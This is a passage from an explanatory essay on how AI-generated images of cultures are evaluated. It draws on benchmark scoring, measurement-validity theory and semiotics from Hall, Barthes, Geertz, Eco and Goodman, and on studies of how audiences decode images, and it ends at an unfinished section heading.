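# Judging cultural representation in AI-generated images: meaning, viewers, settings and the limits of factual correctness

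## What an evaluation of a generated image measures

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. People use these models for illustration, advertising and design, and many of the pictures show a particular culture's clothes, food, buildings and ceremonies. Researchers have built tests of how well the models represent those cultures. Representation here means how a picture depicts a culture or group, including how viewers interpret that depiction. Most of these tests check only whether the objects in the picture are correct.

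OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the output of the company's tools alone at 4 billion images a week. People can look at only a tiny fraction of these images, so they judge a model's quality from small samples with a fixed scoring procedure, and their judgements depend a good deal on what that procedure measures.

### From prompt to score

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) outlines the design that text-to-image models share. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and a second component produces an image from them. In a diffusion model, the second component starts with random noise and removes it step by step, with the prompt guiding every step. Other models predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. Neither design contains an explicit rule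 such as "exactly four objects", or one about who wears which garment at a funeral. The model has learned a smooth mapping from text to pixels, and a correct count has to emerge from that mapping, which is why counting and legible lettering remain hard.

Researchers compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and a procedure for scoring the resulting images. A metric is the rule that produces the score. A rater is a person who judges images for the evaluation, while a viewer is someone who sees an image in ordinary use. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) describes human judgements on a set of prompts as the primary evaluation method, and warns that the choice of prompts strongly affects which model ranks highest. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson,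 Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) name three qualities that evaluations commonly score: faithfulness (whether the image matches the prompt), photorealism and aesthetic value.

In *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026), eleven participants viewed pictures from competing methods side by side, with the methods' names hidden and the order shuffled. They rated how well each picture matched its prompt, using whole numbers from 0 to 5. The researchers divided every rating by 5 and averaged the results, so ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.8. A score near 1 means that most raters thought the picture matched the prompt, but it does not show whether anyone found the picture untrue or insulting.

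Increasingly a program does the rating. Abdoli and colleagues started from about 7,000 written descriptions of real photographs, had a language model grade them for difficulty, and kept the 48 hardest as prompts. Four text-to-image models each produced one picture per prompt. For every picture, one AI model wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight on each: positive weights for things the prompt required, negative weights for faults the picture might contain. A different AI model then acted as judge. It received the prompt, the picture, the rubric and the original photograph, which served as the reference (the thing against which an evaluator checks an image), and it returned a yes or no on each criterion. The score follows from the weights:

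score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) ÷ points possible, with a floor of 0

One prompt asked for a car-shaped mailbox beside a snowy road, with four large tyres, a green metal frame and a sign reading "1118 PRINTERY RD." The rubric for the picture from FLUX.2, one of the four models, listed eight requirements worth 54 points. According to the judge, the picture met seven of them but lost 10 points because the mailbox did not resemble a car. It lost another 17 points for broken geometry, stray objects and garbled characters on the sign, so it scored 27 out of 54, or 50.0%.

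The score is less precise than its decimal place implies. The judge gave the full ten points for a sign that read exactly as requested, but also deducted six points for garbled, incomplete or illegible characters on the same sign. These two decisions are hard to reconcile, and without the penalty the picture would have scored 61.1.

### The measurement chain

A test that measures the wrong thing is harder to notice than a wrong verdict on a sign, which anyone can spot by looking at the sign. Social scientists have long dealt with this problem because much of what they study, such as ideology, social class and democracy, cannot be measured directly with an instrument, as temperature can. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) sets out four levels for political scientists, from a loose idea down to a number. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts these levels to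 the evaluation of generative AI.

Job satisfaction will do as an everyday case. Suppose a hospital wants to know how satisfied its nurses are.

The *background concept* is everything people mean by the term. One nurse thinks of fair pay, another of a decent manager, and a third of whether the work seems worth doing, and all three are using the term correctly.

The *systematized concept* is the explicit definition adopted for a particular purpose. The hospital might settle on how favourably a nurse regards her pay, her hours and her immediate colleagues over the past three months. The hospital also has to name the indicators, the variables that stand for each part, and say how they combine. Here it uses three indicators with equal weight. By choosing this definition, the hospital leaves out whether the work seems worth doing.

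The *instrument* is the working procedure, which consists of an anonymous online form with three questions answered on a scale from 1 to 5 and a rule that averages the answers. In an AI evaluation, the instrument includes the guidelines for raters, how raters are selected, and any scoring software.

The *measurements* are the results the hospital gets when it uses the instrument. The surgical ward scores 3.9 and the children's ward 3.1. If only the day shift received the form, those scores cover only the day shift.

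Systematization turns the background concept into a definition, and operationalization turns that definition into an instrument. Application uses the instrument to produce measurements. Wallach and colleagues add interrogation, in which people examine whether the measurements support the interpretation placed on them, and then revise the earlier stages.

Keeping the stages apart helps because people can object to a score for different reasons. A nurse who complains that the survey ignores the worth of the work is disputing the definition, and rewording the three questions will not satisfy her. If her colleague complains that the ward manager watches people fill in the form, the procedure has to change but the definition can stay. Wallach and colleagues also see a practical benefit in the separation, since a nurse can argue with a definition in plain language but can do much less with a scoring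 script.

They argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept to the instrument, and cite as examples StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models. Both offer a broad definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to apply it. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a social group counts as a stereotype. They may have decided differently from one another, in which case the scores mix answers to two questions. Judging pictures of cultures raises the same difficulty.

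Wallach and colleagues report hearing the objection, in their own conversations, that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. That is a fair defence of a test when its users all want roughly the same thing from it, but a weak one when the people in the pictures and the people who built the test may disagree about what "good" means.

### Why an exact score can measure the wrong thing

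A construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as job satisfaction or good cultural representation. The term comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl formalized construct validity, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recounts. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is said to measure. It is separate from reliability, which is whether repeating the same procedure gives about the same answer.

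Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use a person's height to explain the difference between random and constant error. Each reading from a tape measure equals the true height h plus a small error. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches h. If the tape is missing its first centimetre, every reading also includes the same error b, so the average approaches h + b, and taking more readings does not remove b. Similarly, adding raters to an image evaluation averages out their individual mistakes but does not correct a badly chosen question.

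Their most telling example comes from American health care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed extra support, and many used software that predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that patients with greater needs would cost more. Costs are easy to record exactly, but Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, in which Black patients made up only 18% of those selected for support. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the hospitals were trying to identify needs.

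An instrument can also fail at the narrow job it was built for. GenEval is a benchmark that automatically checks pictures for things like colours, positions and counts, with prompts such as "Five cars on the street". *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generation, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its pictures that the original GenEval program had failed. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them satisfied the prompt, a gap the paper attributes to an ageing scorer. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many passes were mistaken. A better scorer can fix this sort of fault, whereas the hospital software needed a different target.

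Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree, which researchers assess by gathering evidence. Like Wallach and colleagues, they distinguish seven kinds of validity, which the nurses' survey can illustrate.

| Kind of validity | What one asks | In the nurses' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the scores look plausible? | A ward where half the staff has just resigned should not come top |
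| Content | Does the definition cover what matters, and does the instrument follow it? | The worth of the work is missing |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Compare them with a longer, well-tested questionnaire |
| Discriminant | Do they differ from measures of other things? | The score should not simply track a cheerful temperament |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts outside the definition? | Low scorers should resign more often |
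| Hypothesis | Do they bear out what researchers already know about the construct? | Badly understaffed wards should score lower |
| Consequential | What does the act of measuring bring about? | Managers may raise pay and neglect everything else |

Agreement between tests of the same thing is taken as evidence of convergent validity, but two tests that share a mistake will also agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) starts from the problem that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so there is no dependable benchmark to check a new one against. It therefore compares groups of benchmarks, 56 in total, across 53 models to see whether scores on those said to measure similar things are correlated.

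*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only about half of the articles discussed validity and nearly all had at least one weakness. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which summarizes the review, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition. Much of the work on testing culture in images has a similar gap, leaving representation undefined or defining it only by implication.

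### Correct objects in a picture people reject

That last criticism is part of a larger argument in Qadri, Díaz and colleagues' *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025). Drawing on media theory and workshops they held in South Asia, they argue that people judge representation in light of their own experience and the setting in which they see an image, while evaluations reduce it to whether a model can produce recognizable and factually correct artifacts. They call an evaluation thin if it covers only the observable physical content of an image, and thick if it also covers the social meaning that people who know the culture find there. They accept that existing methods may work well for checking depictions of the physical world, but deny that such checks measure cultural representation.

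Suppose someone asks a model for "a primary school classroom" in a certain port town. The uniforms in the picture are the right colour, the writing on the blackboard is in the local script and correct, and the tree outside the window does grow there. The wall is cracked, and the barefoot children gaze up at the camera. Classrooms like this exist in the town. A rubric like the one in the mailbox example could give the picture 100. Parents from the town reject it immediately, because to them it looks like a charity appeal photograph that shows their children as people waiting for rescue.

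A check on what is typical would fail this picture wherever it appeared, but the parents' response might depend on the setting. Defenders of factual tests can reasonably say that the picture gets a fact wrong, since most classrooms in the town look nothing like that, and that the check might have caught the error. But if the same picture ran above a newspaper report on the one school that the council has refused to repair, the same parents might share it themselves.

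Designers have to do more to build a test that could register the parents' objection, and also their change of mind, than to build one that counts uniforms. They first need some account of how image, viewer and setting produce meaning. Then they have to define good representation, decide which facts to check, choose the viewers and the questions to ask them, fix the setting in which those viewers see the picture, and decide what to do when they disagree. After that, they write the rubric and, if the test is to run on thousands of images, build the automatic scorer.

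## How image, viewer and setting produce meaning

The parents immediately saw a charity appeal in the classroom picture, although nobody had asked the model for one and no object in the picture is one. In his chapter *The Work of Representation* (1997), Stuart Hall, the Jamaican-born sociologist who helped found British cultural studies, grouped explanations of how such meanings arise into three types.

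On the *reflective* view, meaning lies in the thing depicted, and a picture reflects it as a mirror would. On the *intentional* view, a picture means whatever its maker meant by it. Hall held the *constructionist* view, that people make meaning with shared concepts and with the signs (words, images, gestures, colours) that stand for them. In his example of traffic lights, drivers stop at red because they have all learned the same code, and blue would work as well if they had learned that instead.

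Hall accepted part of each rival theory. He agreed that a drawing of a rose looks like a rose, though it is still a drawing. He also agreed that people use pictures to express what they mean, but said they must use a code that others know. His own claim was only about meaning, so a constructionist can accept that the wall in the classroom picture is cracked.

The usual tests of generated images fit the two views Hall rejected. Checking a picture against a reference photograph treats it as a mirror of the world, and checking it against the prompt treats it as carrying out someone's intention. Neither test gives an evaluator a reason to consult the parents.

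### An advertisement for pasta

The French critic Roland Barthes gave the best-known demonstration that viewers need shared codes to interpret pictures, just as they do for traffic lights. In *Rhétorique de l'image* (1964), translated as *Rhetoric of the Image* in the 1977 collection *Image-Music-Text*, he analysed a magazine advertisement for Panzani pasta. He chose an advertisement because an advertiser certainly intends a meaning and wants everyone to understand it, which made the analysis easier.

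The picture Barthes analyzed shows packets of pasta, a tin, a sachet, tomatoes, onions, peppers and a mushroom spilling from a half-open string bag, in yellows and greens on a red background. He set aside the words on the labels and in the caption, which a reader needs only French to understand, and divided what remained into two messages. *Denotation* is what a picture literally shows, in this case the vegetables, the packets and the bag. To recognize them, a viewer needs to know only what a picture is and what tomatoes, string bags and packets of pasta are. *Connotation* is what the picture suggests or symbolizes, and understanding it takes much more knowledge. Barthes listed four connotations.

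| What carries it | What it suggests | What the viewer draws on |
|---|---|---|
| The half-open bag with provisions spilling out | A return from the market, so fresh food and home cooking | The habits of a culture that contrasts shopping for oneself with stocking up on tins |
| Tomato and pepper together, with yellow, green and red | Italy, or "Italianicity" | French familiarity with tourist stereotypes |
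| Many different goods packed closely together | Panzani supplies the whole meal, and its tinned concentrate is as good as fresh produce | Barthes names nothing in particular |
| The arrangement of the objects | A still-life painting | Knowledge of art |

The Italian connotation is the difficult one for anyone testing cultural representation. Barthes thought an Italian would hardly notice anything Italian about the tomatoes and peppers or the sound of the name Panzani. The picture seems Italian because of what French people know about Italy, much of it from tourism. If a tester had asked a hundred French readers whether the advertisement looked Italian, nearly all might have said yes, and their agreement would have reflected a French stereotype. Barthes asked no Italians, so his remark about them is a plausible guess.

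He thought that readings vary in an orderly way. They depend on kinds of knowledge (practical, national, cultural, aesthetic) that one can classify. A single person can draw on several kinds at once, reading the same picture as a cook, a tourist and a museum-goer.

Barthes also held that a photograph, at its literal level, is a message without a code. Someone who draws has to follow conventions such as perspective and decide what to leave out. A photographer chooses the subject and the angle but cannot alter the object itself, except by trickery. Viewers therefore take a photograph as evidence of how things were, and they accept its connotations as if these were as plain as the objects it shows.

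Hall (1980), in *Encoding/Decoding*, disagreed with Barthes that a photograph's literal message has no code. He argued that even a picture of a cow depends on a code, but people learn it so early and share it so widely that they forget having learned it. For Hall, the "literal" meaning is the one on which nearly everyone in a community agrees, and the distinction between denotation and connotation is a rough analytical tool, since the two can seldom be separated in practice. His account is more useful for testing because it explains why a check on tomatoes works, since almost everyone agrees on what a tomato looks like, without implying that every check on visible content will be as easy. Photorealistic generated images are also a problem for Barthes's account, because they look like records of scenes that never existed.

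Another of Barthes's examples, closer to the classroom, is a cover of the magazine *Paris-Match* that he saw at the barber's. It shows a young Black soldier in French uniform saluting, his eyes raised, probably towards the flag. Barthes takes the cover to mean that France is a great empire, that all her sons serve her faithfully whatever their colour, and that critics of colonialism therefore have nothing to complain about. A critic who checks the photograph for false details will find none, because the message depends on the soldier being real. Barthes called this use of a picture *myth*. It leaves out the history that put the young man in that uniform and makes the empire seem natural.

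### Captions and neighbours

Any picture can be read in several ways, a property Barthes called *polysemy*, and societies have developed ways of limiting those readings. The most common is to add words, which Barthes called *anchorage*. Anchorage can fix both what a picture literally shows (its denotation) and what it suggests (its connotation). Barthes was unsure what food an advertisement showed until he read the caption, "rice and tuna fish with mushrooms", which settled the denotation. An advertisement for d'Arcy preserves showed a few pieces of fruit scattered around a ladder, which might have suggested a poor harvest. With the caption "as if from your own garden", the fruit suggested something natural and home-grown instead. Barthes used the term *relay* for words that add information the picture does not contain, as in comic strips and films.

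Anchorage affects how people evaluate generated images. A rater usually sees the prompt beside the picture, and the prompt anchors the rater's interpretation. A viewer who comes across the picture later usually does not see the prompt.

In *Ways of Seeing*, the English critic John Berger (1972) printed Van Gogh's *Wheatfield with Crows* and asked readers to look at it for a moment. As Times Higher Education describes the book, the same painting appeared again overleaf with the caption "This is the last picture Van Gogh painted before he killed himself." Berger found it hard to define how the words had changed the image, but he had no doubt that they had, and wrote that the "image now illustrates the sentence."

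Berger's caption is false. The Van Gogh Museum's *Wheatfield with Crows* page calls it a persistent myth that this was the painter's last work, since he made several afterwards, and The Art Newspaper's *Van Gogh's mysterious Wheatfield with Crows* names *Tree Roots* as the picture he was painting on the morning he shot himself. According to the museum, he wanted his fields under stormy skies to express sadness and extreme loneliness, but also to show what he found healthy and fortifying about the countryside. The error doesn't undermine Berger's demonstration and arguably strengthens it, since the caption changed what readers saw even though it was false. But someone who learned to see a suicide note in those crows now has a reason to look again, because a reading can rest on a factual belief about a picture and loses that support when the belief turns out to be wrong.

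Berger's page-turn is a demonstration rather than an experiment, because he had no control group that saw the painting twice without a caption. He went on to argue that words are only one part of the setting, and that a picture's meaning also changes with whatever appears beside it or after it. A detail cut from an allegorical painting becomes a portrait of a girl. Few people besides scholars knew of a Leonardo drawing in London's National Gallery until an American offered £2.5 million for it. The gallery then hung it behind bulletproof perspex in its own room, which Berger compared to a chapel.

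His figures on how far such rooms affect visitors came from a French survey by the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Alain Darbel. When asked which of several places a museum most resembled, 66% of manual workers chose a church, compared with 30.5% of professionals and senior managers. The groups were small (53 and 99 people), but the difference suggests that a setting has no fixed effect either, since the same gallery can remind one visitor of a church and another, perhaps, of a library.

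### The wink

The words "thick" and "thin" come from a story by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Thick Description* (1973), the anthropologist Geertz used the story to set out a programme for his discipline.

Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice, but the winker is deliberately signalling to his friend that they are in on something together, in a code they both know and without the rest of the company noticing. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. Later, unsure of his talent, he practises the parody in front of a mirror, and a camera would still record the same movement.

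Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a *thin description* of the boy at the mirror. A *thick description* is that he is rehearsing a mockery of somebody else's clumsy wink. Geertz places the work of ethnography between the two. The ethnographer has to work out which codes make a movement a wink, a fake wink or a rehearsal, and what each means to the people concerned.

Geertz followed Ryle's schoolboys with a story he had recorded in Morocco in 1968 about events in the highlands in 1912. Robbers attacked the house of a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two of his visitors. A traditional trade pact entitled him to damages of several times the value of his stolen goods. The French had abolished the pact, but a French captain told him, off the record, that he could try to collect. Cohen went into rebel country with a sheikh and some armed men, who seized the robbers' flocks.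 After long talks, the two sides settled on five hundred sheep. When Cohen drove them home, the French took him for a spy, imprisoned him and kept the sheep. Everyone could see the same sheep, but Cohen and both groups of Berbers considered them a lawful indemnity, while the French considered them evidence of dealings with the enemy.

Geertz insisted that culture is public. A wink depends on a code that more than one person knows, so an observer who takes a twitch for a wink has made a mistake. People sometimes take "thick" to mean "subjective", but Geertz meant something close to the opposite. He did warn that an anthropologist's data are already interpretations of other people's interpretations. Qadri and colleagues borrowed his vocabulary for their thick evaluations, and proposals to assess AI by hermeneutic (interpretive) methods are related.

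### Senders and receivers

Barthes described how one person read an advertisement, and Geertz described a misunderstanding between a captain and a trader. Hall wanted a model of what happens when an institution addresses millions of people at once. He first set it out in a discussion paper at the University of Birmingham, *Encoding and Decoding in the Television Discourse* (1973), and later revised the paper into the essay in which he discussed the cow.

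Broadcasters have to turn an event into a story before they can transmit it, using their professional routines, their equipment and their assumptions about the audience. Hall called this *encoding*. Viewers then interpret the programme using their own knowledge and from their own position in society, which he called *decoding*. The meaning they decode may differ from the one that was encoded. Hall thought that when a message fails to get across, viewers more often understand it but decline to take it as intended, although programme-makers usually suppose that viewers have not understood it.

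He described three positions from which a viewer might decode a message. Take a television debate about holding down wages. A viewer in the *dominant* position accepts, on the programme's own terms, that restraint serves the national interest. A viewer in the *negotiated* position agrees that everybody must accept less to beat inflation, but is still ready to strike for better pay at her own factory. A viewer in the *oppositional* position understands the argument fully but interprets every mention of the "national interest" as "class interest".

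Hall argued that encoding limits how people can decode a message, because communication would otherwise be impossible. The possible readings are also unequal, because every society has preferred ones that its institutions support. Hall called his three positions hypothetical and asked others to test them.

The parents' response to the classroom picture looks oppositional, because they recognize its appeal to pity and refuse it. The encoding side of the model fits generated pictures less well, because they have no broadcaster. Whoever wrote the prompt asked for a classroom and probably didn't think about where the children would look. If anyone encoded the upward gaze, it was a large number of photographers and picture editors, none of whom knew that an image generator would one day learn from their work.

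### What viewers made of two television programmes

David Morley, a colleague of Hall's, carried out the requested test in *The 'Nationwide' Audience* (1980). *Nationwide* was an early-evening BBC magazine programme, and Morley and Charlotte Brunsdon had already published an analysis of how it addressed its audience. Morley showed recordings to 29 groups, most with five to ten people who already knew each other from a course or training scheme. Eighteen groups saw an ordinary edition from May 1976, and the other eleven saw one from March 1977 about how the government's budget would affect three families. After each showing, he recorded the group's discussion and assessed which of Hall's positions it came closest to.

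Groups differed systematically in how they read the programme. Bank managers' readings were close to the dominant position. They hardly mentioned the economics of the budget edition, apparently because it struck them as common sense, but complained that the presentation was undignified. Shop stewards, who represent trade union members on the factory floor, had few complaints about the presentation but rejected the economics.

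Class did not predict the groups' responses as a simple version of Hall's theory would suggest. Apprentices, shop stewards and Black students in further education shared much the same class position. The apprentices accepted most of what the programme offered, though cynically, and the shop stewards opposed it. The Black students hardly engaged with it because they found nothing in it that concerned them. Morley concluded that class alone does not decide how people decode, and that organizations and ways of talking, such as those of a trade union, influence how class affects decoding. The students' silence also does not fit easily into Hall's scheme, because a viewer must take a message to be addressed to her before she can accept, negotiate or oppose it.

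Morley's study is good evidence that readings cluster by group, but much weaker evidence about which memberships, including class, produce the clusters. Each occupation supplied only a handful of groups. People watched the programme in a classroom with colleagues, though they might have switched it off at home, and Morley himself later named the artificial setting as a weakness. He also came to think that the three positions combine things that researchers should keep separate, such as whether viewers understand a programme and whether they agree with it. Sujeong Kim re-examined his published material in 2004 and found that social position patterned the responses more consistently than Morley had allowed.

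In *The Export of Meaning* (1990), Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz compared how viewers from different cultures responded to *Dallas*, an American serial, sold around the world, about a rich Texan oil family. Small groups, typically three couples who were friends, watched an episode in one couple's living room. They then discussed it for about an hour with an interviewer, who began by asking them to retell the story. In Israel the researchers recruited Arab citizens, Jews of Moroccan origin, recent immigrants from the Soviet Union and members of kibbutzim (collective settlements). They added groups in Los Angeles and in Japan, where the serial had flopped.

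In their retellings, Arab and Moroccan viewers tended to recount events in order and discuss the characters as if they were real people. Americans and kibbutz members focused on the characters' personalities and motives. The Soviet immigrants often skipped the plot and looked for a message they suspected the producers had planted, such as that the rich are unhappy. The Japanese viewers kept noticing inconsistencies.

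These findings support Hall's broad claim that audiences share ways of decoding, but they do not fit on his single scale from acceptance to opposition. Viewers opposed the programme in quite different ways. Some Arab viewers took the story as true to life and condemned the way its characters lived, while the Soviet immigrants objected to what they thought the programme was meant to make them believe. Other viewers distanced themselves by criticizing how the plot was constructed, or by playing with it. The study reveals little about class, because the researchers chose people of broadly similar class and schooling to bring out the cultural differences.

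One Arab group also got the story wrong. In the episode, Sue Ellen leaves her husband J.R., taking their baby with her, and moves in with her former lover and his father. The group agreed that she had gone back to her own father's house, which they would have considered proper. Their mistake shows a good deal about how they thought a wife should behave.

Both studies were about television, where speech and plot do much to guide viewers' interpretations. A single generated picture with no caption gives viewers fewer cues, so their interpretations might vary more, though neither study tested this.

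### Whether a reading can be wrong

Hall and Barthes both denied that every reading is equally good if viewers make the meaning, a conclusion that would leave nothing to evaluate. But neither gave much of a rule for telling good readings from bad. The Italian semiotician and novelist Umberto Eco tried to supply one. He had made his name defending the reader's freedom, but by the time of *The Limits of Interpretation* (1990) he thought other critics had taken it too far.

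Eco retells an old story about a servant who carries a basket of figs and a letter stating how many figs there are. If somebody finds the letter years later without the basket, they cannot know which figs it concerned or who sent them, and may suspect a code or an allegory. Still, they have to begin from the fact that the letter is about figs. Eco concludes that we may have no rule for picking the best interpretation, but we can often show that one is bad. His test is coherence, so a reading of one part of a work fails if another part contradicts it. He also distinguishes interpreting a work from using it. Someone who pins a postcard of a Greek head above their desk because it looks like an uncle is using the image, which is not a mistake in interpreting it.

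The coherence test rules out a visitor's reading of the classroom picture as a proud record of a well-funded school, because that reading cannot account for the wall and the bare feet. It does not rule out the parents' reading of the picture as a plea for charity, or a teacher's reading that the children are getting on with their lessons in spite of everything. Pictures contain fewer statements than novels, so one part of a picture less often contradicts a reading of another, and the test will rule out fewer readings.

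The British philosopher Richard Wollheim argued for a firmer standard, in which one way of seeing a picture is correct. In an essay he added to the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*, he described *seeing-in*, the experience of looking at a marked surface and seeing something else in it. People can also do this with damp stains and clouds, but nobody who sees a camel in a cloud is right or wrong. A visitor may look at Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII and see Charles Laughton, who played the king in a 1933 film, but the portrait is of Henry. The painter's intention makes it so, provided that he succeeded in making Henry visible to a suitable viewer. With a photograph, correctness depends on who or what was in front of the camera.

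Even Wollheim's account depends on the viewer. His suitable viewer must be sensitive and well informed, so somebody must still decide what information counts and who has it.

Generated pictures fit neither half of Wollheim's standard very well. No camera recorded a real classroom. The person who wrote the prompt intended a school in a certain town, but that intention didn't cover the wall, the feet or the gaze. Tests of faithfulness use the prompt as the standard for the details it specifies. For everything else in the picture, Wollheim's theory offers no obvious replacement for the painter's intention.

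### Depicting a thing, and depicting it as something

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made a distinction in *Languages of Art* (1968) that helps show how far a factual check can go. He pointed out that the question of what a picture represents conflates two others: which thing in the world it refers to, and what kind of picture it is. A picture that shows the adult Winston Churchill as a baby refers to Churchill, and it is a baby-picture. In Goodman's definition, a picture represents something as a so-and-so if it refers to that thing and is, or contains, a so-and-so-picture of it. Goodman's own term for "refers to" was "denotes", which he used in a different sense from Barthes.

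The two questions have separate answers. A picture of a unicorn refers to nothing, because there are no unicorns, but it is still a unicorn-picture. A dictionary's picture of an eagle refers to eagles in general. The classroom picture is like the eagle picture. It matches no particular room, but people will take it as a picture of primary schools in that town.

A factual check can establish whether the picture shows any building named in the prompt, and whether the town's schools have the features it gives them. If the picture depicts a school *as* having a cracked wall, or its pupils *as* wearing blue uniforms, anyone with enough photographs of the town's schools can check whether those features are accurate. A survey of the classrooms would show that the cracked wall is untypical.

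Whether the picture shows the children "as people waiting for rescue" is harder to settle. Evidence about the children can't answer it, because the answer depends on which other pictures this one belongs with. Goodman thought that people sort pictures into kinds by habit and convention, much as they sort furniture into desks and tables. For viewers who have seen charity posters, a bare foot and an upward look make this a charity-picture. A researcher could study that too, by collecting appeal photographs and counting how often the children look up, or by asking people what the picture reminds them of. But the results would be facts about pictures and viewers, which a reference photograph of the school doesn't provide.

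Goodman's distinction therefore does not neatly separate physical content from social meaning. We can identify some of what a picture depicts a thing *as* by inspecting the picture, but some requires a survey, and some requires people who know how others have pictured them before.

### In defence of thin description

Some anthropologists have disputed the idea that thicker description is always better. John L. Jackson Jr.'s *Thin Description* (2013) is about the African Hebrew Israelites of Jerusalem, a community founded by Black Americans who left Chicago in the late 1960s and settled in Israel. Its members make their own films, publish on the internet and answer what outsiders write about them. Jackson objects that thick description encourages ethnographers to believe that they have described a people completely, and perhaps that they understand its members better than the members understand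 themselves. He prefers that ethnographers admit their accounts are partial.

Annelise Riles reached a related position by studying paperwork. For *The Network Inside Out* (2000), she followed Fijian officials and activists as they prepared for the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing. They spent their time on drafts, document layout and the brackets that negotiators put around wording not yet agreed. Their interest lay largely in what was on the page, so an ethnographer who kept looking for a deeper meaning behind the documents would have missed it.

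Some people who look at generated images resemble Riles's officials. A weaver may complain that the border of a ceremonial cloth has four bands when it should have five. She wants the fifth band and is not asking anyone to interpret her. A thin check will find that the band is missing. Jackson's objection applies to the evaluator who reports what a picture means to a whole people after talking to a dozen of them. Someone who counts uniforms claims far less, and anyone with a photograph of the school can correct the count.

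## Defining good representation before measuring it

The weaver who notices that the cloth lacks a fifth band knows exactly what she wants to check, but someone scoring how well a model represents a culture must first decide what to check. The usual terms don't help much, because researchers use the same few words for quite different goals.

### One word, several goals

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) call "representative" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs several meanings together. Its core meaning is that one thing stands for another, as a sample stands for a population. But people use it to describe a typical example, a sample whose proportions match the whole, a collection that covers every group, or, more loosely, anything accurate or inclusive.

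These meanings lead to different judgments when we count pictures. Suppose a model produces 60 pictures of weddings in a country where 80% of couples marry by one rite, 15% by a second and 5% by a third.

| What "representative" means | First rite | Second rite | Third rite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion | 48 | 9 | 3 |
| Balanced | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Covering every group | 58 | 1 | 1 |

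Every set in the table fully meets its own standard and fails at least one of the others. Because all four standards concern only how often a group appears, any of the sets could also contain pictures that insult the couples who marry by the third rite.

Many evaluations of image generators define their goal as the absence of bias. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers, of which 32 dealt with gender and only six with geography or culture. Most of the metrics measured parity, or how evenly a model's images are divided among groups. But skew is measured against a baseline, and researchers choose different baselines. One version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, gave dark skin to more than 80% of the "inmates" it drew, while people of colour make up less than half of American prisoners. If the baseline is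 the prison population, a model that matched it exactly would show no skew, but its images might still trouble anyone who thinks that population is itself the product of injustice. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) treats a measured skew as bias, and reserves "fairness" for work that also states a norm or threshold for the model to meet.

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) studied whether generated pictures look like the places where people live. They showed 540 people in 27 countries pictures of ten common things, such as houses, kitchens and weddings, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected those in their own surroundings. When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39, and only the United States and India scored above 3. Naming the country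 raised the average to 3.49.

The study tested two models that are long out of date, but its definition is still instructive. When the prompt named a country, the study requested a "typical" house there, then asked viewers about their own surroundings. Someone in a city flat could therefore mark down a farmhouse that most of her compatriots would recognize. A parent whose child's school has a cracked wall like the one in the classroom picture could give that picture a 5 while detesting it.

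Diversity is another goal, and it can conflict with factual correctness. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) recall in *Back to the Communities* that Google's Gemini responded to a request for Nazi soldiers with a racially mixed group, because of an attempt to enforce diversity regardless of what the user had in mind. What adds diversity also varies by place. A woman from Kashmir who took part in workshops that Qadri and colleagues held in South Asia pointed out that Muslim women in hijabs may add diversity to images in the West but are the majority where she lives. To her, a diverse set would include Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions.

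Kiden and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and found that many never defined "culture" either. Researchers used proxies, measurable stand-ins such as nationality, food, clothing or festivals, and few studies combined demographic, material and non-material ones. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) looks at 35 papers on models that interpret images and reports that a significant number did not ground their categories or methods in the study of visual culture. In one example, a benchmark has a picture of a rice cake with questions about its name and when people in the Philippines usually sell it, but none about whether it has religious significance or who normally makes and eats it. The researchers present the 35 papers as an illustration of where the field is heading, so the papers can't reliably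 show how common the problem is.

### The typical and the wished-for

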